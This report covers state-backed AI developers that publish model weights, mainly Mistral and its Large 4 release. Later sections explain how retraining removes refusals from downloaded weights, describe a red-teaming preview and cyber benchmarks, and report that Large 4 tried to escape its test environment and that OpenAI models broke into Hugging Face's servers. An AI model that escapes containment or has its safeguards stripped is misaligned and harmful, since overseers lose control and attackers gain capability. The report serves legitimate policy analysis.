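# National AI programmes and state-backed developers that publish their model weights

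## What sovereign AI programmes are and what publishing weights means

Sovereign AI is the usual name for a state's effort to control the AI it depends on, including data, computing power and models. About 90 per cent of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in the United States and China. Companies from those two countries have also built nearly all of the highest-ranked large models, the general-purpose programs that write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out tasks on a computer. Many other governments now fund or favour a developer at home. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, had recorded 184 government-backed projects by June 2026. France, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), India, South Korea and Switzerland each have a large model of their own, and developers in all five countries let anyone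 download at least some of their models.

### What a state may want to control

Sovereign AI has no settled definition. *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (Stanford HAI, 2026) distinguishes a hard version, in which every component comes from inside the country, from a soft one, in which the state accepts foreign suppliers but keeps some control and some power to regulate. According to the paper, the hard version costs too much for most countries. Under the soft version, suppliers keep their leverage, and a government may feel safer than it is. The paper recommends asking why a government wants less dependence, and at which layer of the technology.

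National programmes commonly involve four layers: data, computing power, the model and deployment. Data means the text, speech and images a model learns from, and a state may want large collections in its own languages. Computing power means chips, the data centres that house them and the electricity to run them. The model is the trained program. Deployment covers who runs the finished service, on whose servers and under which country's law. A state can have one layer without the others. The American company Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index, so a country that trains its own model may well use American hardware.

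CNAS finds that most governments care less about having built a model than about being able to run, modify and govern it at home, without depending on a foreign company's online service or licence terms. A developer can train an existing model, called the base model, further on national data, or train a new one from scratch. Of the 25 projects in the index that name their base model, 14 use Llama, from the American company Meta. Models trained from scratch made up about 40 per cent of model projects by mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), and all of them lag far behind the leading models. Analysts at Chatham House, the London policy institute, consider relying on a foreign model that anyone can download much better than relying on a closed one, but they still count it as dependence.

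A state may care where a model comes from because the model's answers can conflict with the state's own position. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, described the Dokdo islands, which South Korea holds and Japan claims, as disputed territory. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) reports that this answer spurred Korean efforts to build models that reflect the national position. The paper also warns that companies now sell "sovereign" data centres, clouds and models to governments, and so get to decide what "sovereign" means.

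### Who builds a national model

Governments that want a model seldom build one inside a ministry. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a guide for governments, written partly by researchers who worked on the national models of Singapore and Switzerland. It describes several other arrangements, and the five countries use four of them.

A state research institute is a public body with its own technical staff, such as the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute (TII), which makes the Falcon models. In a university consortium, public universities pool their researchers and share a publicly owned supercomputer, as they did in Switzerland to build Apertus. A subsidised private firm belongs to its shareholders but receives grants, chips or data under a state programme. SK Telecom, a South Korean phone company, received government grants for its model A.X K1 and bought the chips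 itself. Finally, a state may favour a firm with contracts, public praise and diplomatic help without paying for any of its model development. Mistral AI in France comes closest to this. In November 2025 the French and German governments announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to supply AI for public administration.

The line between subsidy and favour is unclear, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) offers a workable test in its rules for inclusion. A project needs both a documented instrument, such as a law, contract or grant agreement, and a material contribution, such as money, land, tax credits or computing time. Praise in a press release does not qualify, and neither does a contract that only buys a ready-made AI service.

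A national champion is a company that a government favours with money, contracts or political support as the country's contender. TII and the Swiss universities are not companies, so the term does not fit them. The distinction matters because a public institute does not need to make money from its model, whereas a company that gives its model away must sell something else.

### What weights are, and two ways to use a model

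A large model is a network of simple calculating units, and each connection between two units has a strength, called its weight. During training, the developer feeds in text, and an algorithm measures the errors in the model's predictions and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce them. After trillions of words, the model's abilities are stored in the finished weights. A.X K1 has 519 billion of these trained numbers, or parameters, which fill about 519 gigabytes at one byte each. Anyone can download such a model and store it on an ordinary disk, but far fewer people can run it at home, because just holding it in memory takes at least four of the chips on which SK Telecom trained it.

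Most people use a model over the internet, sending questions to the developer's servers, where the model runs, and getting back only the answers. Because the developer keeps the weights, it can ask users to identify themselves, log their requests, block some of them, close an account or replace the model at short notice. Lu and colleagues point out that a government using a model this way sends its data outside its own network and has the service only as long as the supplier provides it. Some suppliers will instead install a private copy in a cloud that the government approves, without publishing the weights.

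Open weights means the developer publishes the trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Users who run the model themselves don't send their questions to the developer, so a hospital can keep patient records on its own machines. A university can train the model further on a language the developer neglected. But the developer can no longer see or stop misuse.

### Why nobody can recall a release

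*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could withdraw it by restoring the previous version, because users reached the model through the company's servers. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could not have recalled the downloaded copies.

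Hugging Face could delete a model's files. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes this as a real barrier for casual users, but anyone who already has a copy can still keep it, run it and pass it on. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version, but the flaw remains in every copy whose owner does not switch and in every product built on the old version.

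### Refusals, and how they come off

Developers train most models to refuse certain requests. The main training run gives a model broad knowledge, both useful and harmful. In a shorter stage afterwards, the developer rewards good answers, including refusals when a user asks for help with a weapon. This stage changes how the model responds much more than what it knows, so someone who holds the weights can train the model further to weaken the refusals while keeping the knowledge. Many companies also run separate programs that filter requests and answers, but a user running the model on a private machine can leave these out.

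Casper and colleagues report that people have already retrained thousands of published text models specifically to disable safeguards. They conclude that a user can undo any safeguard with enough retraining, so a developer can only hope to make the work burdensome.

One remedy is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model learns less that someone could later uncover. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this protected a model against hostile retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. Casper and colleagues report that filtering out whole scientific fields seems to give lasting protection, but that one attempt at filtering for gpt-oss had no useful effect. They add that it remains unclear whether a developer can remove a model's skill in attacking computers without also removing its skill in defending them.

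### Degrees of openness, and licences

The developer of a fully open model publishes its weights, its training code and all or most of its training data. Apertus is fully open. Most downloadable models are not, though people often call any of them "open source". With only the weights, an outsider can run the model and change it but has to rely on the developer's account of what went into it. With the data as well, the outsider can look for private information or copyrighted books, check whether the test questions were in the training text, and in principle repeat the whole training. Lu and colleagues note, however, that a country that publishes its training data gives up whatever advantage that data had given its model.

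The licence determines what a user may lawfully do with the files. A permissive licence allows commercial use, changes and redistribution with few conditions. SK Telecom published A.X K1 under Apache 2.0, a common permissive licence, so a bank in South Korea or Brazil may download the model, train it on its own documents and sell the result without asking SK Telecom, provided that it passes on the licence text and marks its changes. A restricted licence limits some uses of the published weights. Under Meta's licence for Llama 4, most companies may build products with the model and sell them, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users must first ask Meta for permission.

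A licence gives the developer grounds to sue anyone who breaks its terms, but it does not change the files. A criminal who has a model's weights can do as much with them whether the licence is restrictive or permissive.

### Training compute, dangerous capabilities and safety frameworks

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operases that go into training a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that chips perform on decimal numbers). A rule of thumb gives a rough figure:

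training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the corrections to the weights takes about four more, for a total of six. A.X K1 uses only 33 billion of its parameters for any one token, and SK Telecom's training text held about 10 trillion tokens. One pass through that text therefore took about 6 × (33 × 10^9) × 10^13, or 2 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a fifth of the 10^25 FLOP above which EU law presumes that extra safety duties apply.

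The figure is useful because a developer can calculate it before training begins, and because more compute has generally produced more capable models. But it has become a less reliable guide to capability. Bengio and colleagues attribute a growing share of recent progress to the later stages of training and to letting models compute for longer before they answer. A small model can also gain much of a larger one's skill by training on the larger one's answers, which takes a tiny fraction of the compute.

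For safety, compute is a stand-in for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as carrying out serious cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Developers test for them with expert question sets, practical tasks such as breaking into a test network, and uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without the model. Testing an open-weight model as released covers only part of the risk, because others may retrain it. OpenAI therefore retrained gpt-oss for harmful purposes itself before release, and reported that even those versions stayed below the level that its rules class as high.

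Such rules make up a frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish one. Frameworks most often cover chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI that acts on its own. They typically define levels of capability and commit the developer to a specific step if a model reaches each level. Version 1.1 of Meta's framework has three risk levels. At "moderate" Meta may release the model with suitable precautions, at "high" it will not release it, and at "critical" it stops development.

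Many of the usual steps in these documents, such as monitoring, filtering and checks on who the users are, work only while the developer controls access to the model. A developer that publishes weights gives up that control, so nearly everything depends on what it tests and decides before release. It is uncertain how binding the promises are. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues found no standard external audits of whether companies keep to their frameworks, and few frameworks with numerical limits on risk.

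### The five countries

South Korea has several developers in a state competition, including SK Telecom, and India supports both BharatGen and Sarvam AI. The table lists Falcon H1 for the UAE. *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reported on a ranking of sovereign AI for the first half of 2026, which the UAE led because of this model.

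| Country | Main developer | Type of body | Main model |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral AI | Private firm that the state favours | Mistral Large 4 (October 2026) |
| United Arab Emirates | Technology Innovation Institute | State research institute | Falcon H1 (2025) |
| India | Sarvam AI | Subsidised private firm | Sarvam's models of February 2026 |
| South Korea | SK Telecom | Subsidised private firm | A.X K1 (December 2025) |
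| Switzerland | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | University consortium | Apertus (2025) |

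## France: how Mistral became a national champion

Of the main developers in the five countries, Mistral AI owes the least to a state programme. Arthur Mensch, formerly of Google DeepMind, founded it in Paris on 28 April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. In May 2026 Mensch, the chief executive, testified under oath to a parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence. He said the founders' time at large American companies had convinced them that an oligopoly was forming, and that they set up Mistral to counter it (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). They started with about 15 people, trained a language model and gave it away, which Mensch described as a way to dislodge established companies.

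### Five funding rounds

Mistral raised its first €105 million about a month after it was founded, before it had a product. Clubic's *Mistral AI est-elle encore une entreprise française ?* traces the investors from that round to the September 2026 round and puts the total raised at more than €6.5 billion, including loans.

| Date | Amount | Lead investor | State-backed investors taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
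| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (United States) | Bpifrance (France) |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (United States) | None named |
| June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst (United States) | Sanabil (Saudi Arabia) |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | Bpifrance, Mubadala (Abu Dhabi) |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Scaleup Europe Fund (EU), Luxembourg |

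American venture capital firms led Mistral's first three funding rounds, and manufacturers led the last two. ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips, paid €1.3 billion for 11 per cent of the company and became its largest shareholder. Samsung invested up to €1 billion, according to Clubic, and wants to use Mistral's models to improve its memory chip production. Between those two rounds, Mistral's valuation rose from €11.7 billion to more than €21 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mistral calls the latest round the largest equity fundraising ever by a European technology firm.

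Politics helped Mistral when, in June 2026, the American government restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's most advanced models. In a Reuters report carried by Boursorama, *Mistral valorisé à environ 21 milliards d'euros après une levée de fonds*, Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, said that access to such systems had proved to depend on political considerations. Anthropic's valuation is nearly 40 times Mistral's, according to the same report.

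### What public bodies own

Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, lends to companies and buys shares in them. Bpifrance (2025) confirms that it joined Mistral's funding in 2023. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) lists Bpifrance among the existing investors who took part again in September 2025.

Bpifrance's stake is less clear. Clubic estimates that before the latest round the three founders held about 35.5 per cent and all French shareholders together a little over 62 per cent. That leaves roughly 27 per cent split between Bpifrance and the other French investors, including the telecoms owner Xavier Niel and the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé.

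The new public shareholders have small stakes too. An investment of €3 billion in a company worth €21 billion buys about 14 per cent of it, and the Scaleup Europe Fund and the state of Luxembourg share that stake with Samsung and several private funds. If French shareholders bought none of the new shares, their combined stake fell to about 53 per cent. The Scaleup fund is only partly public. The European Commission set it up, with roughly €5 billion, so that Europe's largest technology companies need not raise money abroad. But a private firm, EQT, manages it, and its backers include the bank Santander.

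None of these holdings gives a government control. Clubic reports that the founders still decide the company's direction and that no outside investor can force decisions on them. A parliamentary inquiry has proposed that the French state take a "golden share" of about 5 per cent, a holding with special rights, so that it could block a new shareholder it considered a threat. The proposal suggests that the state does not already have that power through Bpifrance.

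Bpifrance's purchases of Mistral shares complicate the view that the state favours the company without paying for its models, because the bank's money was pooled with other investors' and helped pay for research. Unlike a grant, though, the investment gave the bank shares that it can sell.

### Public customers and the armed forces

Mensch named three public customers in France: Dinum, the directorate that runs digital policy across the ministries; Caisse des Dépôts, the state-owned financial institution; and France Travail, the employment agency. Mistral also formed a partnership with SAP and the French and German governments in November 2025. It makes about 30 per cent of its sales in France and 75 per cent in Europe.

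Mensch told the Assemblée nationale that Mistral also works with the armed forces ministry and with allies of France. He said the company explains at the start of a project how reliable its tools are, and the army alone then decides how to use them, because it has a democratic legitimacy that a company lacks. Export controls apply, since the technology has both civilian and military uses. Mensch was answering a question about Anthropic's dispute with the American defence department, and he said that Mistral, unlike some others, claims no right to review what the military does with its products.

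Mensch wanted more public orders and fewer subsidies. Public demand makes up nearly half of Europe's GDP, he argued, and governments should concentrate it on AI, where European companies have something of value to sell. This would also suit Mistral, because a subsidy might go to any of its competitors, whereas a policy of buying European would leave governments with few other suppliers of large models.

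### The fight over the EU AI Act

In November 2023, weeks before the EU's institutions agreed on the AI Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, and preferred codes of conduct. Mistral, then seven months old, had a former minister to argue its case. Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral through his consulting firm in April 2023 and advised the company on public affairs until February 2024.

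O testified under oath the day after Mensch, as recorded in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026). He approved of the Act's original design, which sorted uses of AI by risk, and regretted that the EU had since postponed some of the duties on high-risk uses. He objected to the rules for models that negotiators added later, because they depend on the computing power used in training, whether the model helps a weather office study clouds or a website suggest cat videos. He compared models to hammers, which the law does not regulate, although it forbids hitting people with them. He would have accepted heavy duties for risky uses, or for companies with very large numbers of users.

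Cyrielle Chatelain, the member of parliament responsible for the inquiry's report, replied that a hammer does not decide where it strikes. She also argued that a model's power determines what its owner can do with it. O wrongly said that a developer above the threshold must ask for authorisation. The Act requires only that the developer notify the Commission and take on extra safety duties. He was also concerned about small firms, but few start-ups will come near the threshold. SK Telecom used only about a fifth of that much compute for A.X K1. Lighter paperwork still applies below the threshold.

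Chatelain's criticism was also personal. O had handled digital policy for the state and was working for Mistral by the time the talks ended, and people speak differently for a government than for a company. O replied that his views had not changed, and that the provisions he opposed dated from September 2023, long after he left office. He addressed the suspicion that he had changed his mind for money, but not the question of access, as he was a shareholder arguing against rules that would bind his company while the president he had served was still in office.

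Mensch said that only large companies can absorb the cost of new rules, so in practice the rules favour the Americans, who also have far more lobbyists in Brussels. Mistral's compliance team has five people out of about 1,000 employees, which he called manageable for Mistral but frightening for someone starting out. Chatelain observed that the Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O replied that Mistral was founded before the Act and might not have been founded after it.

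O acknowledged that Mistral had expressed scepticism at the time, but his testimony does not show how much the company influenced the French position. The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The final Act has binding duties for general-purpose models, with lighter documentation requirements for those that developers release under a free and open licence.

### From Apache to closed and back

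Mistral has changed how much it gives away several times. The dates below come from Mistral AI's list of its own posts. *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025), also by Mistral AI, gives the licence for Large 3, and heise online's *Mistral AI* gives the licence for Medium 3.5.

| Date | Model | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 September 2023 | Mistral 7B | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| 26 February 2024 | Mistral Large | Not published | Closed |
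| 24 July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | Published | Research licence, no commercial use without a separate agreement |
| 2 December 2025 | Mistral Large 3 | Published | Apache 2.0 |
| 22 May 2026 | Mistral Medium 3.5 | Published | Modified MIT licence |

In May 2024, between the releases of its first two Large models, Mistral introduced its own Non-Production License. The standard MIT licence is short and permissive, but Mistral modified it for Medium 3.5, so a company that wants to build on that model has to read the modification first.

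The sequence looks commercially motivated. In 2023 nobody had reason to pay an unknown start-up for a model, but releasing a free one with 7 billion parameters showed that Mistral's team could train models. Once Mistral had a model that customers might pay for, it kept the weights private. The research licence of July 2024 was a compromise that let academics study Large 2, while companies needed Mistral's permission and presumably had to pay for it.

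By December 2025, Mistral was competing with Chinese developers whose strong models anyone could download, so a closed or restricted model had become harder to sell. The announcement of Large 3 described it as one of the best permissively licensed open-weight models in the world, and ended by offering paid custom training. The evidence that Chinese competition led Mistral to release the model openly is mostly the timing. Growing demand from governments and manufacturers for models they can run themselves would have pushed Mistral the same way.

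Even the most open of these models are not fully open. The European Open Source AI Index's entry *Mistral Large 3* finds weights published under Apache 2.0 but no information about the data used in the main training run. The entry is somewhat imprecise, since several of its links lead to files for Mistral 7B, a different model.

### Did public money require openness?

Nothing in the public record suggests that state backing led Mistral to publish its model weights. Mensch presented open release as the founders' own strategy. Bpifrance describes its AI investments as support for young companies with innovative technology. Its deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, told an Assemblée nationale inquiry that the bank concentrates on fields, including AI, where it thinks French companies can still win (*Compte rendu n° 30*, 2026). The stated purpose of the Scaleup Europe Fund is to keep companies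 from having to look for capital abroad, and the proposed golden share concerns who may own Mistral.

The licence history is better evidence than any of these statements. Mistral released a closed flagship eight months after Bpifrance first invested. Bpifrance invested again in September 2025, when the most recent model in the table was still Large 2, which had a research licence. A shareholder that insisted on open weights would probably not have invested again. Shareholder agreements are usually private, so an unpublished clause could still require openness, but openness appears to have been Mistral's own choice, and the company dropped it for its best model when that seemed profitable.

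### What Mistral sells

Free model weights are of little use to a customer without the machines to run them. Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and needs a server with eight high-end Nvidia chips, while Medium 3.5 has 128 billion and needs four. Mistral earns its income from the hardware, software and services that go with its models.

Mensch said customers can pay in two ways. They can use models on Mistral's machines and pay by the token, for example €1 per million tokens sent and €3 per million returned. Or Mistral can install its platform on the customer's own servers. The customer then pays for the hardware, and Mistral charges a licence fee for the software and a fee for the engineers who adapt it to the business. A bank may therefore download Large 3 for free and still pay Mistral for the tools that let the model carry out tasks, for training on the bank's documents and for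 support. Bergqvist put the number of customers at more than 125 in September 2026 and expected annual recurring revenue of $1 billion by the end of the year.

The weakness of this business model is that anyone may host an Apache-licensed model. Amazon and Microsoft offered Large 3 on their own clouds from the day of its release, and Mistral cannot charge them for the weights. It can compete with them on price, knowledge of its own models, or the promise that data stays with a European company.

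That promise requires data centres. Mensch estimated that one gigawatt of capacity costs $50 billion over five years and brings in about $20 billion a year in revenue. The gross margin of about half pays for training new models. Mistral wants to reach one gigawatt by 2029, but its September 2026 funding round would cover only about 7 per cent of the cost. Much of the rest has to come from lenders and partners. The Straits Times' *Mistral AI raises at $31 billion valuation in Samsung-led round* (2026) reports that Mistral borrowed $830 million for a centre outside Paris, which will use Nvidia chips, and committed €1.2 billion to another in Sweden. In July Microsoft agreed to invest billions in computing infrastructure for Mistral in Europe. Mistral also plans to rent out capacity to other companies.

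Mistral earns money by running models for customers. In August 2026 it began to offer them models from other developers as well as its own, starting with GLM 5.3 from Z.ai in Beijing, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*. The offer is in some tension with Mensch's warning to parliament in May that without European models France would depend on choices made in the United States and China, and on the biases that follow from them.

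The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation* reports Mensch's defence that a Chinese model on Mistral's machines creates little dependence because the data stays in Mistral's systems. That addresses the concern about data but not the one about bias, which comes with the weights. Mensch conceded that relying on Chinese models for long would be risky, since nobody outside knows when the next version will come or whether China will restrict exports. He argued that customers need a supplier that trains its own models to be sure of getting better ones. Mistral itself went about five months without a major release before unveiling Mistral Large 4 in October.

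## France: the release of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026

Mistral released Large 4 in two steps. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview, which customers could use only on Mistral's servers, and on 29 October it put the weights on Hugging Face for anyone to download. During the three weeks in between, Mistral kept training the model while security firms and state bodies tested its cyber abilities. Mistral had published the weights of Large 3 on the day it announced that model.

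### A trillion parameters, 52 billion at a time

Mistral AI's developer documentation, *Mistral Large 4* (2026), lists 1.05 trillion parameters for the model, of which 52 billion are active for any one token. Press reports on the preview put the active parameters at 49 billion. Large 4 is a mixture of experts, a network with many parallel parts, only a few of which work at a time. It has 128 of these parts, and four work on each step along with one more that always runs, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, which cites the model card (the technical description that accompanies the weights).

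The number of active parameters determines how much calculation each token takes, which helps explain the price. Mistral charges $0.70 per million input tokens and $2.10 per million output tokens for Large 4. Medium 3.5 has about an eighth as many parameters but costs $1.50 and $7.50, according to Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra*.

The memory needed depends on the total number of parameters, because the chips have to hold all of them, active or not. At one byte each, Large 4's parameters take up about 1,050 gigabytes. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* mentions compressed versions, at one byte or half a byte per parameter, that run on four to eight of Nvidia's B200 or B300 chips. A server with eight of those chips costs hundreds of thousands of dollars.

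### The preview and its testers

Ordinary customers reached the preview through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Journal du Net reports that Mistral monitored this access and automatically blocked malicious requests, especially those related to cyberattacks. Mistral set up a second, private API for leading security firms and state authorities. According to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*, these partners used the same model with less moderation and expanded cyber abilities. Mistral called the exercise red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults.

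The less restricted version was more useful to test. When a model refuses to write a working attack, the tester learns something about its safeguards but not whether it could have written the attack. Once the weights are public, a determined attacker can remove the refusals, and the resulting model would probably behave much like the version the partners had.

Mistral refined Large 4 after testing with governments and corporate users, and says this improved the model's performance, according to UA.News' *Mistral releases Large 4 for cybersecurity*, which relays a Channel NewsAsia report. Mistral has said less about what the tests revealed. It would be more useful to outsiders to know whether any tester broke into a realistic network with the model's help, and how much expertise that took.

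According to Cybernews, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that the model had tried to go beyond its testing environment, the closed-off set of machines in which a developer lets a model act. He said that Mistral had expected this and was able to prevent it. It is hard to judge how serious the attempt was without knowing what the model tried, how often, or what stopped it. OpenAI's models had gone further in July, when they broke into Hugging Face's servers during testing. Mistral's assurance covers only its own machines. Anyone who runs Large 4 as an agent, a program that takes actions by itself, has to build the containment again, and many will do it less carefully.

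### Three more weeks of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a training method in which a model attempts tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour the approaches that worked. In programming, for example, the model tries to repair a faulty program, perhaps many times, and a set of tests can check each repair automatically. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the steps in the successful attempts more likely. The method suits coding and some security work because a computer can check whether a program runs or an attack succeeded.

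Stock credited the gains between the preview and the release to three more weeks of this training, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). The model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well a model completes command-line tasks, rose from 28 to 41 per cent. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1, a closed model, scored 60.9 per cent.

A gain of that size in three weeks complicates the testing. The partners began with a weaker model than the one Mistral published, and the extra training was partly aimed at cybersecurity. They may have received newer versions during the month, but if not, their findings apply to a noticeably less able model than the one now on Hugging Face. Mistral also said at the preview that the training showed no sign of levelling off, so the October weights are unlikely to be its last or strongest.

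### The scores and where they come from

Nearly all the published figures come from Mistral. Some are from tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent company that compares AI models, but Mistral chose which of those results to publicise.

| Test | Result | Version | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 28.3%, later 41% | Preview, later release | Mistral |
| Reproducing and then fixing a real software flaw | 82% | Preview | Mistral, citing Artificial Analysis |
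| Artificial Analysis Cyber Index | 51% | Release | Mistral, citing Artificial Analysis |
| Cybench, 40 exercises from security competitions | 93% | Preview | Mistral |
| Refusal of harmful requests | 96.6% | Release | Mistral |

The 82 per cent comes from a single task in the Cyber Index, which measures how well models find and fix security flaws in real software. Computertrends reports that the model has to reproduce a real vulnerability in open-source software and then repair it, and that no other model in the comparison scored higher. The released model got 51 per cent on the whole index, so this task seems to suit it unusually well. The task involves attack as well as defence, because to reproduce a flaw the model has to write something that triggers it, which is also how an attacker begins.

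Cybench is a set of exercises that usually require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. According to ITPro's *Meet Le Chonk*, Mistral said that closed models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused parts of the work. These scores therefore reflect willingness to do the exercises as much as skill. GPT-6 Astra might solve most of them if it did not refuse, so the result is a good reason for a defender to prefer Large 4 but weak evidence that Large 4 is better at hacking.

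Accounts of the model's 96.6 per cent refusal rate differ. News.at describes it as the share of malicious cyber requests that the model turned down. A Russian-language report on ixbt.com, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), calls it an average over three tests, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm. JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT consist of harmful questions on many subjects, and AgentHarm tests whether a model will carry out harmful multi-step tasks, such as fraud. None of the three is mainly about cyberattacks, so the model's refusal rate for malicious cyber requests could be higher or lower.

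Mistral says the figure is the highest among open models. The model still answered about one harmful request in 29, though, and a real attacker can rephrase a request until it works. It would also help to know how often the model refuses legitimate security researchers, because Mistral's safeguards are supposed to distinguish defensive from offensive work, and its pitch to security teams depends on that distinction.

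Outside judgements were more restrained. Artificial Analysis rated the preview roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, Nolan reports, but found that it cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral has since said that the released version uses 47 per cent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, the strongest Chinese rival. At the same token price, that would roughly halve the cost per task, but it doesn't show that the fourfold gap has closed, because the comparison is with a different model.

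Reports also differ on how the released model ranks. Ixbt.com repeats Mistral's claim that it leads open models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whereas Nolan, using the company's own figures, reports a tie with GLM-5.3. The model card shows Chinese open models ahead of it in Artificial Analysis's general ranking. News.at notes that all the test scores it cites come from Mistral.

### The argument that defenders need the weights

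Mistral justifies publishing a model with these abilities by arguing that closed models refuse work that defenders need to do, and that their owners or a government can cut off access.

The complaint about refusals is well founded. Someone who wants to repair a security flaw often has to prove first that it is real, which can look like preparing an attack. A closed model's filter has only the request to go on, and may block it. Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief science officer, told Journal du Net that some customers could not defend themselves with closed models because they had little or no access to them. Mistral adds that attackers increasingly trick the same models into helping them, so the filters may hinder honest users more than criminals.

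The best evidence is the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to Nolan, the company's team first tried to respond with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, which refused much of the work. The team then switched to an open model from Z.ai in Beijing. In a real emergency, one American company's safety rules slowed the response to an incident that another American company's models had caused.

Mistral can support its complaint about access with the American export order of June 2026, which forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. Stock said that business continuity is the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries. According to Computertrends, Mistral also argues that losing a model during a cyberattack is itself a security risk. Stock argued that nobody can cut off access to a model once its weights have been copied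 across the internet.

Neither complaint quite shows that Mistral had to publish the weights to everyone. Mistral's private API gave vetted defenders a model with fewer restrictions than the public one, and a developer could offer such access permanently. Mistral is keeping a similar arrangement, since news.at reports that partners such as Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms group, get a specialised variant. But vetting tends to favour large, well-connected firms, and a small town's IT department would probably wait a long time for approval. Stock's stated ambition was to give everyone these means of defence.

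The case for publishing weights is stronger when it comes to the risk of a shutdown, which vetted access does not remove. But Mistral already installs models on customers' own servers under contract, and a customer with a private copy could keep working through an export ban. Publication also protects people who have no contract with Mistral and makes it useless for a government to pressure the company. However, it also means Mistral cannot withdraw the model from attackers. According to UA.News, Stock acknowledged that public release protects users from a shutdown but also allows anyone to use the model. Mistral has conceded that Large 4 could make real attacks easier and says it adjusted its safeguards accordingly.

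Whether defenders or attackers gain more from the same weights depends largely on speed. Defenders with access to the source code can search it before anyone else does and fix the flaws they find. But a fix protects only those who install it, and many organisations take weeks or months to do that. During that delay, a model that can reproduce a known flaw helps attackers exploit it. Large 4's 82 per cent result measures an ability useful to both sides, but does not show which side gains more.

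The Hugging Face story also slightly weakens Mistral's case, because the team already had an open model that did the job. Large 4 is somewhat stronger on cyber tasks and comes from a European supplier. Like Mensch, Stock warned that China might restrict exports of future models, and he added that someone could alter a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. Customers running Large 4 cannot inspect its training data either, so for the second risk Mistral offers them a reason to trust the supplier but no way to check the model.

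Cybernews reports that Mensch has dismissed American AI executives' warnings about existential danger as self-serving. Mistral's argument is open to the same suspicion, because the company trails the best closed models and gains if it persuades customers that being closed is the problem. Self-interest does not determine whether either side is right, and the July incident supports Mistral's complaint about refusals regardless of who makes it.

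### Which safeguards survive the download

The ixbt.com report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* relayed Mistral's warning that the monitoring and blocking on its API do not automatically carry over to downloaded copies, and that teams hosting the model must add their own protections. Mistral also adjusts its safeguards as it monitors live use, which it can do only on its own servers.

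The trained refusals are part of the released weights and will stop careless or unskilled users. A capable user can still train them away, although the model's size makes this harder. Retraining all trillion parameters takes a great deal of hardware, but other methods need less because they leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on. If one person succeeds and shares the result, others can use the model without the refusals.

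A company that hosts the model can add a filter, and Mistral offers one. In August 2026 Mistral AI published the weights of Shieldstral, a small safety model, under Apache 2.0. The operator gives it a text or image, a yes-or-no question such as whether the content promotes violence, and instructions on how strict to be. Shieldstral then calculates one number for "yes" and one for "no", and converts the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

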